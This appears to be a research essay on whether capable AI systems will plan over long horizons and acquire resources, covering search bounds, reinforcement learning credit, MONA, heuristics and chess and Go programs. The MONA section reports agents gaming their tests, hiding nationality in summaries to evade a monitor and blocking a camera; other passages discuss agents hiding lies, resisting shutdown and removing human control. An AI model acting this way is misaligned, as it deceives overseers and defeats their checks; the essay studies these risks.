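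### What looking further ahead can guarantee

For a planner with an exact model of the world, there is a standard bound on how far it can fall short of optimal. Let ε be the largest error in its scores for end points. (In the earlier discussion of near-optimality, ε was the permitted shortfall.) Let H be the number of steps it looks ahead, and suppose it always finds the best plan of that length according to its scores. If it plans again after every step, its shortfall is at most

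2γ<sup>H</sup>ε / (1 − γ).

With one step of lookahead, the planner may overrate the action it chooses by up to ε and underrate the best action by up to ε. The scores apply one step later, so discounting reduces the possible loss from each choice to 2γε. The planner may make this mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the formula's one-step bound, 2γε/(1 − γ), as stated in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025).

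Bertsekas points out that looking H steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead and scoring the result by solving the remaining H − 1 steps. Each additional step of planning multiplies the largest scoring error by at most γ, so the one-step bound extends to any H.

At γ = 0.99, each extra step reduces the bound by only 1%, so halving it takes about 69 more steps. If the planner has two options at each step and examines every sequence, those steps multiply the size of the tree by 2<sup>69</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. At γ = 0.9, seven extra steps are enough, and the tree grows by a factor of only 128. Search therefore takes far more computation for an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards.

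Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total at γ = 0.99 is 100. If the scoring error can be as large as 5, the planner has to look 459 steps ahead before the bound guarantees a shortfall below 10. If the error is at most 0.05, looking one step ahead is enough.

These are worst-case figures, and real planners may do far better. For example, a scorer that overrates every position by the same amount never changes the planner's choice. But the bound also assumes a perfect model and a complete search. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to include errors in both, and looking further ahead doesn't remove those errors.

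### Making long-range search affordable

Long-range search is practical because planners don't have to examine every sequence of actions. They can use abstraction, for example, which means ignoring differences that don't matter. In the 100-step task, an agent that can either work or build at each step has 2<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. But its future depends only on how many steps remain and how much of the tool it has built. There are about 1,100 combinations, and a computer can find the best action for each almost instantly. An abstraction can leave out something important, though, such as whether a rival also wants the materials for the tool.

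Subgoals divide a long search into shorter ones. With two options at each step, a 60-step problem has about 10<sup>18</sup> sequences. Six separate ten-step problems have 6,144 in total. This saves almost all of the work if the subgoals are good, but the planner may miss the best overall plan if they aren't.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, tested a version of this on web tasks such as finding a product that meets several conditions. One model, the planner, passed subgoals to another, which clicked and typed. Dividing the work this way raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 20.4% to 44.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better on its own, improved only from 36.0% to 40.7%. Enlarging the planner helped more than enlarging the other model. This is good evidence that subgoals help, but the planner may have produced them from familiar patterns without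 comparing alternatives.

Newer models don't always do better when a task is divided into subgoals. *WybeCoder* (2026) tests ways of writing software together with a proof that it is correct. Dividing the proof into subgoals worked better than a single continuous attempt for Gemini 3, but worse for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

A learned evaluation can also substitute for searching further ahead. The agent in the earlier example looked only 15 steps ahead and never built the tool, because it gave no value to anything after those steps. Suppose it also had a learned evaluation that accurately estimated future output. After building the tool and using it for five steps, it would have produced 10 units and could expect 170 more. After 15 steps of ordinary work, it would have 15 units and could expect at most 150 more, even if it built the tool then. It would therefore build the tool at once,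 although its search still ended after 15 steps.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a planner that adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the rewards it predicts directly. In one simulated navigation task, planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one step ahead, but planning nine steps ahead eventually performed the same as planning five. Depth may matter more in chess. Bertsekas reports that long lookahead is currently believed to contribute more than learned evaluation to the success of AlphaZero-like programs.

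Good evaluations help language-model agents by catching mistakes early. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task only 7.7% of the time. Making three attempts at the whole task and keeping a successful one raises this to 21%. If a perfect checker instead lets the agent try each step up to three times, the agent completes the task 99.4% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but a real agent may make the same mistake every time.

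### Errors in the model of the world

When a planner's model of the world is inaccurate, looking further ahead can make its choices worse. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed why by comparing planning to fitting a curve through a few noisy measurements. A flexible curve can pass through every point and still predict badly, because it fits the noise. Similarly, a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could look best, so the planner is more likely to choose one that looks best only because the model is wrong.

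If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the best policy doesn't depend on predictions. As γ rises, more policies can become optimal under some model of the world. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the planner's loss that has two parts. The loss from ignoring distant rewards falls as the planner's γ rises, while the loss from model error grows. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second part by at least 100, and a planner would need at least 10,000 times as much data to offset that.

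One test of the theory used 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. A planner received limited data about each problem, and its plans were judged at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. With little data, the planner often did better when it planned with a lower γ. The best γ for planning tended to rise as the planner received more data.

More recent results fit this pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varies the planning horizon of a system that learns a model of four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual six-step horizon. Model error may not explain the whole decline, because the planner examined the same number of candidate plans at every horizon and so covered a smaller share of the possible plans at longer horizons.

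Defenders of long-range search can reply that models improve as systems gather data, which lengthens the best planning horizon. A planner can also adjust its horizon to the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that estimates how far the model can be trusted around each state, and finds that this method makes learning more efficient. Such a planner could look far ahead in a familiar warehouse but only a little way ahead in an unfamiliar city.

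Some tasks also can't be done with a short horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ isn't a feasible remedy when a task is long and rewards are rare. An agent that receives its only reward after 500 steps learns nothing useful from a planner that ignores everything after step 20, unless a scorer measures its progress. But when the model is accurate, planning with a short horizon loses little on some problems. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and environment that limit this loss.

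### Errors in the scorer

A harder search is also more likely to find mistakes in the verifier. In the earlier table, quality was random and the verifier was perfect. Suppose instead that one attempt in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives a worthless result the highest score. The selected attempt then has an average quality of 0.90 with either 10 or 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug, so the average quality falls to 0.37, and it keeps falling with further search.

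Real tests do have such gaps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, report evidence that a substantial share of the apparent successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into training data. Passing a test can therefore be quite different from doing the job, though this evidence doesn't show how much extra search makes the problem worse.

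AlphaGo Zero largely avoids the problem because the rules of Go determine who wins. The network may misjudge a position, but training corrects it using the game's actual result. It is similarly hard to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, although somebody still has to state the right theorem. Elsewhere, developers can improve the tests, check intermediate steps or limit how hard the system searches. Chen and colleagues warn that if developers use similar step-by-step checks to train agents and to evaluate them, training and evaluation may share the same errors.

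A system that exploits its scorer falls short of what its users want, but this doesn't make it less likely to acquire resources. It may be close to optimal for the flawed score it is pursuing, and the theorem about optimal agents would then apply to that score. For example, if a company scores an agent by its account balance at the end of the month, a strong search may find that borrowing money raises the score.

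### From checkable tasks to open-ended action

Go is unusually well suited to search. The rules determine exactly what each move does, the program can examine thousands of continuations without playing them, and its opponent can make only legal moves. Writing code against software tests and constructing formal proofs share some of these advantages, since an agent can discard a failed attempt and start again.

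An agent running a business can't send ten different offers to the same customer, see how each turns out and then take back nine. It has to compare the offers in a simulation or predict the customer's reactions itself, and either method may be wrong. It may also have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good, and by then many other things will have affected the result. Gains from sampling with a reliable verifier are therefore weak evidence about how much search would improve such decisions.

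But open-ended projects contain many parts that an agent can check. A company's strategy may be hard to evaluate, but an agent can test whether its website works. Better search on these parts makes the whole project cheaper and faster, even if people still choose the strategy.

The results of some acquisition strategies are also easy to check. An agent can see whether it has gained access to a computer or whether money has arrived in an account. Wang and colleagues found that parallel teams help with exploit development, among other tasks. Search could therefore make systems good at obtaining particular resources before it makes them good at long-range planning in general. They would still need some reason to look for those resources, such as an instruction, a learned habit or an evaluation that accounts for the resources' later value.

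## The case from reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning can train a system to acquire resources even if nobody asked it to. The system attempts a task, receives a reward that depends on how the attempt went, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did when the reward was high. If getting money or access early in a long task leads to a higher reward later, training will strengthen that behaviour. The strength of this effect depends on how long the tasks are and how much of the system's ability comes from reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

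### Imitation and outcomes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text that people have already written. At each point in a document, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next, treating the earlier text as fixed. The model's predictions never become part of the document, so they can't make later tokens easier to predict. More computing power might help a model predict text better, but this training never rewards the model for obtaining it. Some writers call a model trained this way consequence-blind.

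The same applies when developers train a model to copy demonstrations. Suppose a model learns from records of 100-step jobs in which 30% of the workers built the tool from the earlier example. It will learn to build the tool about 30% of the time, whether or not the tool is useful.

Imitation can still produce far-sighted behaviour. If workers in the training data built a tool for long jobs and skipped it for short ones, a good imitator will do the same, because it copies choices that people made with the consequences in mind. It can also play a power-hungry character when the text includes one. But its training gives no reason to expect more resource acquisition than the data contain.

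### How credit reaches an action

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, write the update that the common methods share as

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) × (Q<sub>t</sub> − b<sub>t</sub>) ].

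- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, and J(θ) is the total reward the agent can expect with those numbers. ∇J(θ) is the direction of change that raises this reward fastest.
- E is an average over episodes, which are complete attempts by the agent itself. Σ<sub>t</sub> adds up the steps of an episode.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the agent takes action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>. The term ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub> is the direction of change that makes this action more likely.
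- Q<sub>t</sub> is an estimate of the total reward that follows the action.
- b<sub>t</sub> is a baseline, usually the reward the agent could expect from that state anyway. If Q<sub>t</sub> is higher than the baseline, the action becomes more likely, and if it is lower, the action becomes less likely.

An action affects which states come next, and Q<sub>t</sub> includes the rewards the agent earns in those states. Training therefore credits an action with its consequences up to the end of the episode. When developers train language models on tasks with checkable results, they typically set the discount factor γ to 1, so a reward counts in full however late it comes.

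In the tool-building example, ten unproductive steps double later output. Suppose an agent is at first equally likely to build the tool immediately or ignore it, and the baseline is the average of the two scores.

| Episode length | Score without the tool | Score with the tool | Baseline | Credit for building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 15 | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 80 | 65 | +15 |

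The agent learns to leave the tool alone when trained on 15-step episodes and to build when trained on 50-step episodes, with no other difference in training.

But training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. Suppose the agent decides afresh at each step whether to build, and does so 1% of the time. It will complete the ten building steps in about one 50-step episode out of 14 billion. In the others, every building step loses a unit of output and gains nothing, so training makes building even rarer. An agent that has learned from people to finish the tools it starts would not have this problem. So imitation can supply a strategy that reinforcement learning would almost never find by itself but will strengthen once it appears.

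### From long tasks to goals

On one version of the argument, a language model learns to pursue outcomes to the extent that its training consists of reinforcement learning on long tasks that require general problem-solving. Short tasks reward an action mostly for its immediate merits, so the agent comes to resemble someone who follows rules, whereas on long tasks more of the reward depends on what the action makes possible later. General tasks matter because an agent might otherwise learn to pursue outcomes in only one kind of task.

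People who make this argument expect the change to be gradual. Models learn by imitation first, and this seems to shape them more strongly than reinforcement learning does. A model can also usually keep a helpful character without doing worse at mathematics. Developers could therefore add a good deal of reinforcement learning before anything dangerous happened, though competition might push them past that point. Early signs would be modest, such as an agent that logs into a server at the start of a task because it will need access later. Such signs are hard to interpret because a competent person would do the same, so a model imitating people might too.

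In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so the AI must have some way to find actions that would. Byrnes thinks that in practice it can only imitate people or search for actions that bring about a future it desires. He calls the second method consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work this way, and he argues that they use any available means unless programmers prevent it. For example, an agent that loses reward for lying may learn to avoid getting caught. Evolution restrained humans by giving them social instincts, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent.

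In February 2026, Byrnes believed that language models owed their abilities almost entirely to imitation, and that this was why they weren't ruthless. He expects imitation to take AI systems no further than existing human knowledge. He imagines millions of them sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only selecting ideas for their consequences could keep working for that long.

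One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and asked whether a model could learn by imitation how people invent things, and so acquire their social instincts along with their inventiveness. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much imitation and reinforcement learning each contribute. A small language model was trained to do household chores in a text-based game. It completed 4.1% of the tasks before this training, 43% after copying ideal solutions, 72.8% with standard reinforcement learning, and 91.4% with the paper's own method. In this game, the model learned more from practice than from demonstrations. But it had already learned language by imitation, and household chores are very different from inventing a science.

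Byrnes's argument doesn't require near-optimal agents. An agent can make frequent mistakes and still treat people and rules only as means to its goal. If it tries to deceive somebody to get money and fails, it was still trying to acquire resources. Its mistakes affect how many opportunities it notices and how often it succeeds.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that success on long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are nearly the same thing. Large projects run into surprises, and a system completes them only if it keeps adjusting its actions to reach the target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what a system does and makes no claim about its feelings. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry,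 loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks would reward such persistence more than short ones. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of presenting an obstacle. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, while one that overcomes nine obstacles in ten completes it 61% of the time. On a five-step task, their completion rates are closer, at 77% and 98%.

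Soares adds that the system may pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. A persistent system with the wrong goal might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

This argument gives more reason to expect persistence than long-range planning. An agent can follow the heuristic "if one way fails, try another" without predicting anything. Some long tasks also need less foresight than they appear to. A novelist who wants to foreshadow an event can decide on the event first and refer to a note about it while writing earlier chapters. A review of Soares's essay points out that a system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its wish to finish the task. The reviewer adds that developers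 might design the system's wants so that they don't carry over to new situations, or might simply keep people involved in long projects.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent that plans over long periods far more effectively than people and aims to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it if they may at some point withhold that reward. They extend this concern to all sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", however developers produce them, and propose that governments forbid anyone to build them. They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers may have to give a system a chance to escape human control to learn whether it would. The argument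 assumes an agent that already plans better than people, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will produce one.

### Noisy and missing rewards

Long episodes teach an agent to plan only if training can identify which actions led to the result. Suppose each step adds independent random noise to the total reward, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The noise in the total then has a standard deviation of 2 units after four steps and 10 after 100. Detecting that one action added a single unit therefore takes about 25 times as many episodes when they last 100 steps instead of four. Each episode is also 25 times as long, so training needs about 625 times as many steps to detect the same effect.

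The noise can grow much faster when a single mistake ruins the whole attempt. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same correct action may then lead to success in one episode and failure in the next, depending on what the agent does afterwards. The resulting variance can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

GRPO, a widely used training method, has an agent attempt the same task several times and compares each result with the average. It then gives every action in an attempt the same credit. In the household game, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with GRPO completed 76.7% of the tasks that needed at most four steps, but 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in an identical situation received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another.

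Rewards can also be too rare for a model to learn from. If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, 92% of the groups contain no success. Every attempt in such a group scores zero, the same as the group's average, so the model doesn't change. In the household game, 39% to 47% of attempts completed only part of the task, and they earned no more reward than attempts that achieved nothing.

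Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, gives credit for milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it. It divides each attempt at these points and rewards the actions that led to each milestone, giving earlier actions slightly less. It also compares an agent's work on a milestone only with other attempts that reached the same one, so a later failure doesn't count against that work. This raised the share of attempts that contributed to learning from 23.7% to 82.0%.

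Jiang and colleagues instead use hindsight, collecting the actions from successful attempts and giving extra credit to actions that resemble them. A second network measures the resemblance by meaning, so two wordings of the same search query count as nearly the same action. Pooling similar actions reduces the noise but can introduce errors, since an action may resemble a successful one and still be a mistake.

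Another option is to change the training environment. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) had the environment suggest useful actions during the first half of training and give fuller information about the task during the second half. It gave this help at random, half of the time, and the researchers tested the agents without it. Most results improved, but one model's score fell from 41% to 34% on requests that left out essential information. The researchers suspect the hints made agents too ready to carry on when they should have asked a question.

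| Method | Test | Standard training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Longest household tasks, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 53.5% | 92.9% |
| Hindsight | Questions requiring searches, 7-billion-parameter model | 39.5% | 44.1% |
| Hindsight | Text-based crafting game, 7-billion-parameter model | 87% | 93% |
| Enriched environments | Average over two models and three training algorithms | 42.6% | 45.4% |

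These results show that developers can reduce both problems, at least on a small scale. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The longest household tasks were those with ideal solutions of eight or more steps, and Yuan and colleagues limited episodes to 15 steps in the pilot study they based their method on.

An agent can also improve on long tasks without learning to weigh distant consequences. If developers make the finished tool a milestone in the earlier example, they reward an agent for building it even in a 15-step task, where the tool isn't worth building. BEACON limits this problem by also comparing final results. Still, an agent needs less foresight to do well when its training method relies more on nearby subgoals.

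### Consequences beyond the episode

Many acquisition strategies take months or years to produce results. If a developer trains an agent on year-long projects, the first results arrive after a year, when the model may already be obsolete. Running 1,000 copies in parallel produces more results, but not sooner. A simulation can be faster, but the agent can learn only about the consequences that the simulation's designers included.

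A critic, a second network that predicts future reward, can let training credit an action before its consequences arrive. Like the learned evaluation in search, an accurate critic would favour building the tool even if the episode ended before the tool's benefits outweighed the effort of building it. But the critic's predictions about year-long projects may be poor if there is no data on how such projects turn out. Jiang and colleagues also found that PPO, a method with a critic, was more stable than GRPO but slower, because the critic took time to become useful.

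An agent might also learn to plan on short tasks and then apply the skill to longer ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents can behave sensibly over long periods even if training rewards only their next action. For example, language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

Whether this happens depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose an agent produces one unit per step and can repeatedly spend ten steps producing nothing to double its rate. On the 25-step tasks it trains on, investing once yields 30 units, compared with 25 for not investing and 20 for investing twice. One agent learns the heuristic "invest once, then work". Another learns to compare the gain from a further investment with the output it would lose while investing. Both get the best possible score in training, but on a 100-step task the first produces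 180 units and the second 5,120.

Training on tasks of many lengths would help, because the heuristic would then fail during training. But a set of heuristics, such as a rule for each range of lengths, might still succeed.

AI systems trained on short tasks could also use external memory to complete long ones. The reader who objected to Byrnes's claims about imitation imagined capable adults who could remember only the past hour, and suggested that they might still invent a great deal by taking careful notes. Similarly, an AI system trained on hour-long tasks could leave instructions for its next session and so finish a year-long project, even though its training rewarded it only for how well each session went.

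### Short training horizons and far-sighted approval

Developers may be able to get useful long-term behaviour without training agents to optimise over a long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which rewards an agent only for its current step and relies on an overseer for foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

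In a 50-step version of the tool example, a finished tool adds 40 units to later output, or 4 units for each building step. An overseer who understands this can give each building step an approval score of 4. That is more than the 1 unit the agent would get from ordinary work, so it learns to build. If the overseer sees no use for the tool and gives no approval, the agent learns to keep doing ordinary work.

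Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards. Training therefore doesn't reward it for preparing a trick that raises its reward several steps later. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed the tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that even a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

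In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

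The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent with a long training horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

Blocking the camera resembles an acquisition strategy, since the agent first gains control over something and then uses it to score more. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for this small world almost exactly, so the result shows that a longer horizon makes blocking worthwhile but leaves open whether a typical learning system would discover it. The two language-model experiments are better evidence that ordinary training can find such strategies, but their episodes had only two steps.

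MONA works only if the overseer judges actions without seeing their results. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the summaries again, in a way that the copy would pick up. MONA also can't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that just stores the expected answers, or stop an agent from acquiring resources that the overseer thinks it should have.

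MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. In a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. A developer could reduce this problem by lengthening the training horizon slightly. In the grid experiment, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task when approval was noisy. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons were long enough for the agent to learn to push in a box but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

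## The view that capable systems can remain heuristic

Developers who use MONA deliberately give an agent a short training horizon, but a capable system might also do without long-range planning when nobody has designed it to. Rules of thumb take less computation than planning and are sometimes more accurate, and a system that relies on them can beat human experts without using some of the available strategies. If AI develops like this, growing capability won't bring systems close enough to optimal for the prediction about resources to hold.

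### Settling for good enough

Economists long described people as if they knew all their options, foresaw every consequence and could always work out the best choice. In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed replacing this picture with one of behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that people and animals actually have (*Bounded Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the 1950s he also suggested that people "satisfice" instead of maximising, which *Homo Heuristicus* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) explains as finding a good-enough solution. A satisficer looks through the options and takes the first one that meets a threshold.

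Taking the first option that is good enough can be the best policy when searching uses a lot of resources. Suppose options vary evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and each one examined subtracts 0.02 from the agent's score. An agent that takes the first option above 0.8 will examine five on average and end up with an average quality of 0.9, for a score of 0.8. An agent that examines 100 options will find one worth 0.99 on average, but the search will subtract 2. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a distant digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the standard theory of rational choice, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

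However, the best threshold depends on how much examining each option reduces the agent's payoff. If the reduction is 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the agent should hold out for 0.98. A smaller penalty for computation therefore pushes even a sensible satisficer toward the best available option.

A satisficer's threshold also determines whether it needs more resources. In the earlier 100-step task, ordinary work yields 100 units, so an agent that wants 90 can ignore the tool, but one that wants 150 has to build it. Satisficing prevents resource acquisition only when the agent can meet its threshold without it. Some theorems about power-seeking also apply to satisficers.

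### Simple rules and scarce data

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends heuristics more strongly than Simon did. Gigerenzer (2008) rejects the ideas that heuristics are always second-best and that people use them only because their minds are limited. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review evidence that using less information, computation and time can make judgements more accurate.

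A simple rule can replace a hard calculation, as in catching a ball. If a player watches the ball and runs so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, they reach the right place to catch it without having to estimate its speed, angle and spin or compute where it will land. Brighton and Gigerenzer report that dogs chasing a Frisbee follow the same rule, as do bats, birds and dragonflies hunting prey.

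Simple rules can also predict better than complex ones when data are scarce. Suppose a shop sells 102 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6. One manager always expects to sell 100, so their estimate of the average has a squared error of 4. Another manager estimates the average from past sales, with an expected squared error of 36 divided by the number of days observed, which is 9 after four days, 4 after nine and 1 after 36. The manager who ignores the data does better for the first eight days and worse from the tenth. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues similarly found that planners with little data often did better with a shorter planning horizon.

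In one of the best-known tests of a simple rule, researchers built stock portfolios of companies whose names people recognised. Collins, in a review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, reports that the portfolios of German companies beat the market indices whether Germans or Americans, experts or laypeople, had chosen the companies. The portfolios of American companies did so only when Germans had chosen them. The researchers warned that this was a single experiment in a rising market and that the result may have been luck.

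AI developers have vast amounts of data about short coding tasks but far less about how year-long projects turn out. Simple rules may therefore stay competitive longest in the decisions where long-range planning would matter most. But their advantage shrinks as data accumulate, and it depends on the rule suiting the situation. A bakery manager who always expects 100 customers would underestimate demand after a rival bakery closed.

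### Why exact planning is hard

An agent usually can't see everything that matters. A company doesn't know what its rival is developing, and a robot can't see behind a door. The agent then has to base its choices on its whole history of observations, so a complete plan must cover every history that could occur. Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over ten steps, it could have to choose in 1,023 different situations, so there are 2<sup>1023</sup> possible plans, or about 10<sup>308</sup>.

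Clever methods avoid checking every plan, but they have limits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan under partial observation is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve every problem of this kind in a reasonable time. If they are right, no AI system, however capable, will plan perfectly in every case.

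This claim is about the hardest cases. Mathematicians prove such results by encoding difficult logical puzzles as planning problems, and a system that manages a warehouse will rarely face one. Suppose the only thing the agent can't see is whether a door is locked. It can then summarize everything it has observed in one number, the probability that the door is locked. If the planner rounds this probability to the nearest percent, it has to consider only about 1,000 combinations of probability and time over ten steps. Each rounding changes a plan's expected value by at most half a percent of the difference between its value with the door locked and its value with the door unlocked, so the resulting plan should be nearly as good as the best one.

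Rounding isn't enough when many hidden facts interact. With ten independent locks, there are about 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of rounded probabilities. The planner has to simplify further, and for some problems even a good approximation is hard to find. But an agent rarely needs to solve the whole problem to see that a master key would help. When it can reinvest over 100 steps, as in the earlier example, even a plan that falls 90% short of the optimum has to include some investment. The difficulty of planning is therefore a strong reason to doubt that agents will plan perfectly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will acquire resources.

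### Strong chess without search

For decades, chess was the standard example of a task that needs search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could play without search. They took 10 million games between people and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates.

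The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move in a single pass, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It never works through the positions that could follow. The largest version of the network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

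Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, which they rated on a different scale, so the figures aren't comparable with 2895. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, the column without search gives the rating of the network that estimates who will win.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | not tested |
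| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | not tested | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2935 |

Leela's network without search came within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero with search, so a better heuristic can replace a good deal of planning. But adding search raised Leela's rating by another 440 points, enough to score about 93% against the network alone. The strongest program in 2025, Stockfish 17, relied on search, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

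A good evaluation can also reflect facts about the distant future. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a network that identifies fortresses, arrangements of pieces that a stronger opponent can never break through. A program relying on search alone might have to examine a great many moves to establish that nothing would change. In one such position, the network finds the only move that saves the game and correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

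The transformer's weaknesses show what it loses by not planning. In a winning position, it may estimate a nearly 100% chance of winning for several moves, and it can switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them. In one game it passed up mate in three for mate in five, with no guarantee that it would follow through. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in clearly won positions, so the program's results involved a little search. The program also makes occasional tactical mistakes, and it can't plan ahead to avoid a draw by repetition because its only input is the current position. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, possibly because programs punish its mistakes more severely and, unlike people, don't resign when they are losing.

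The experiment is better evidence that a system can act without searching than that it can become capable without learning from search. Stockfish needed the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor to label the training data, and the network learned from those labels. No comparable program exists for founding a company or running a research programme. A system that relies on heuristics for such work would have to learn them from people, from its own experience or from a planner good enough to imitate. The network might also search internally, which researchers have to test by examining its workings.

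### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurish play

A system can outperform every human on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary's training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's, yet the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

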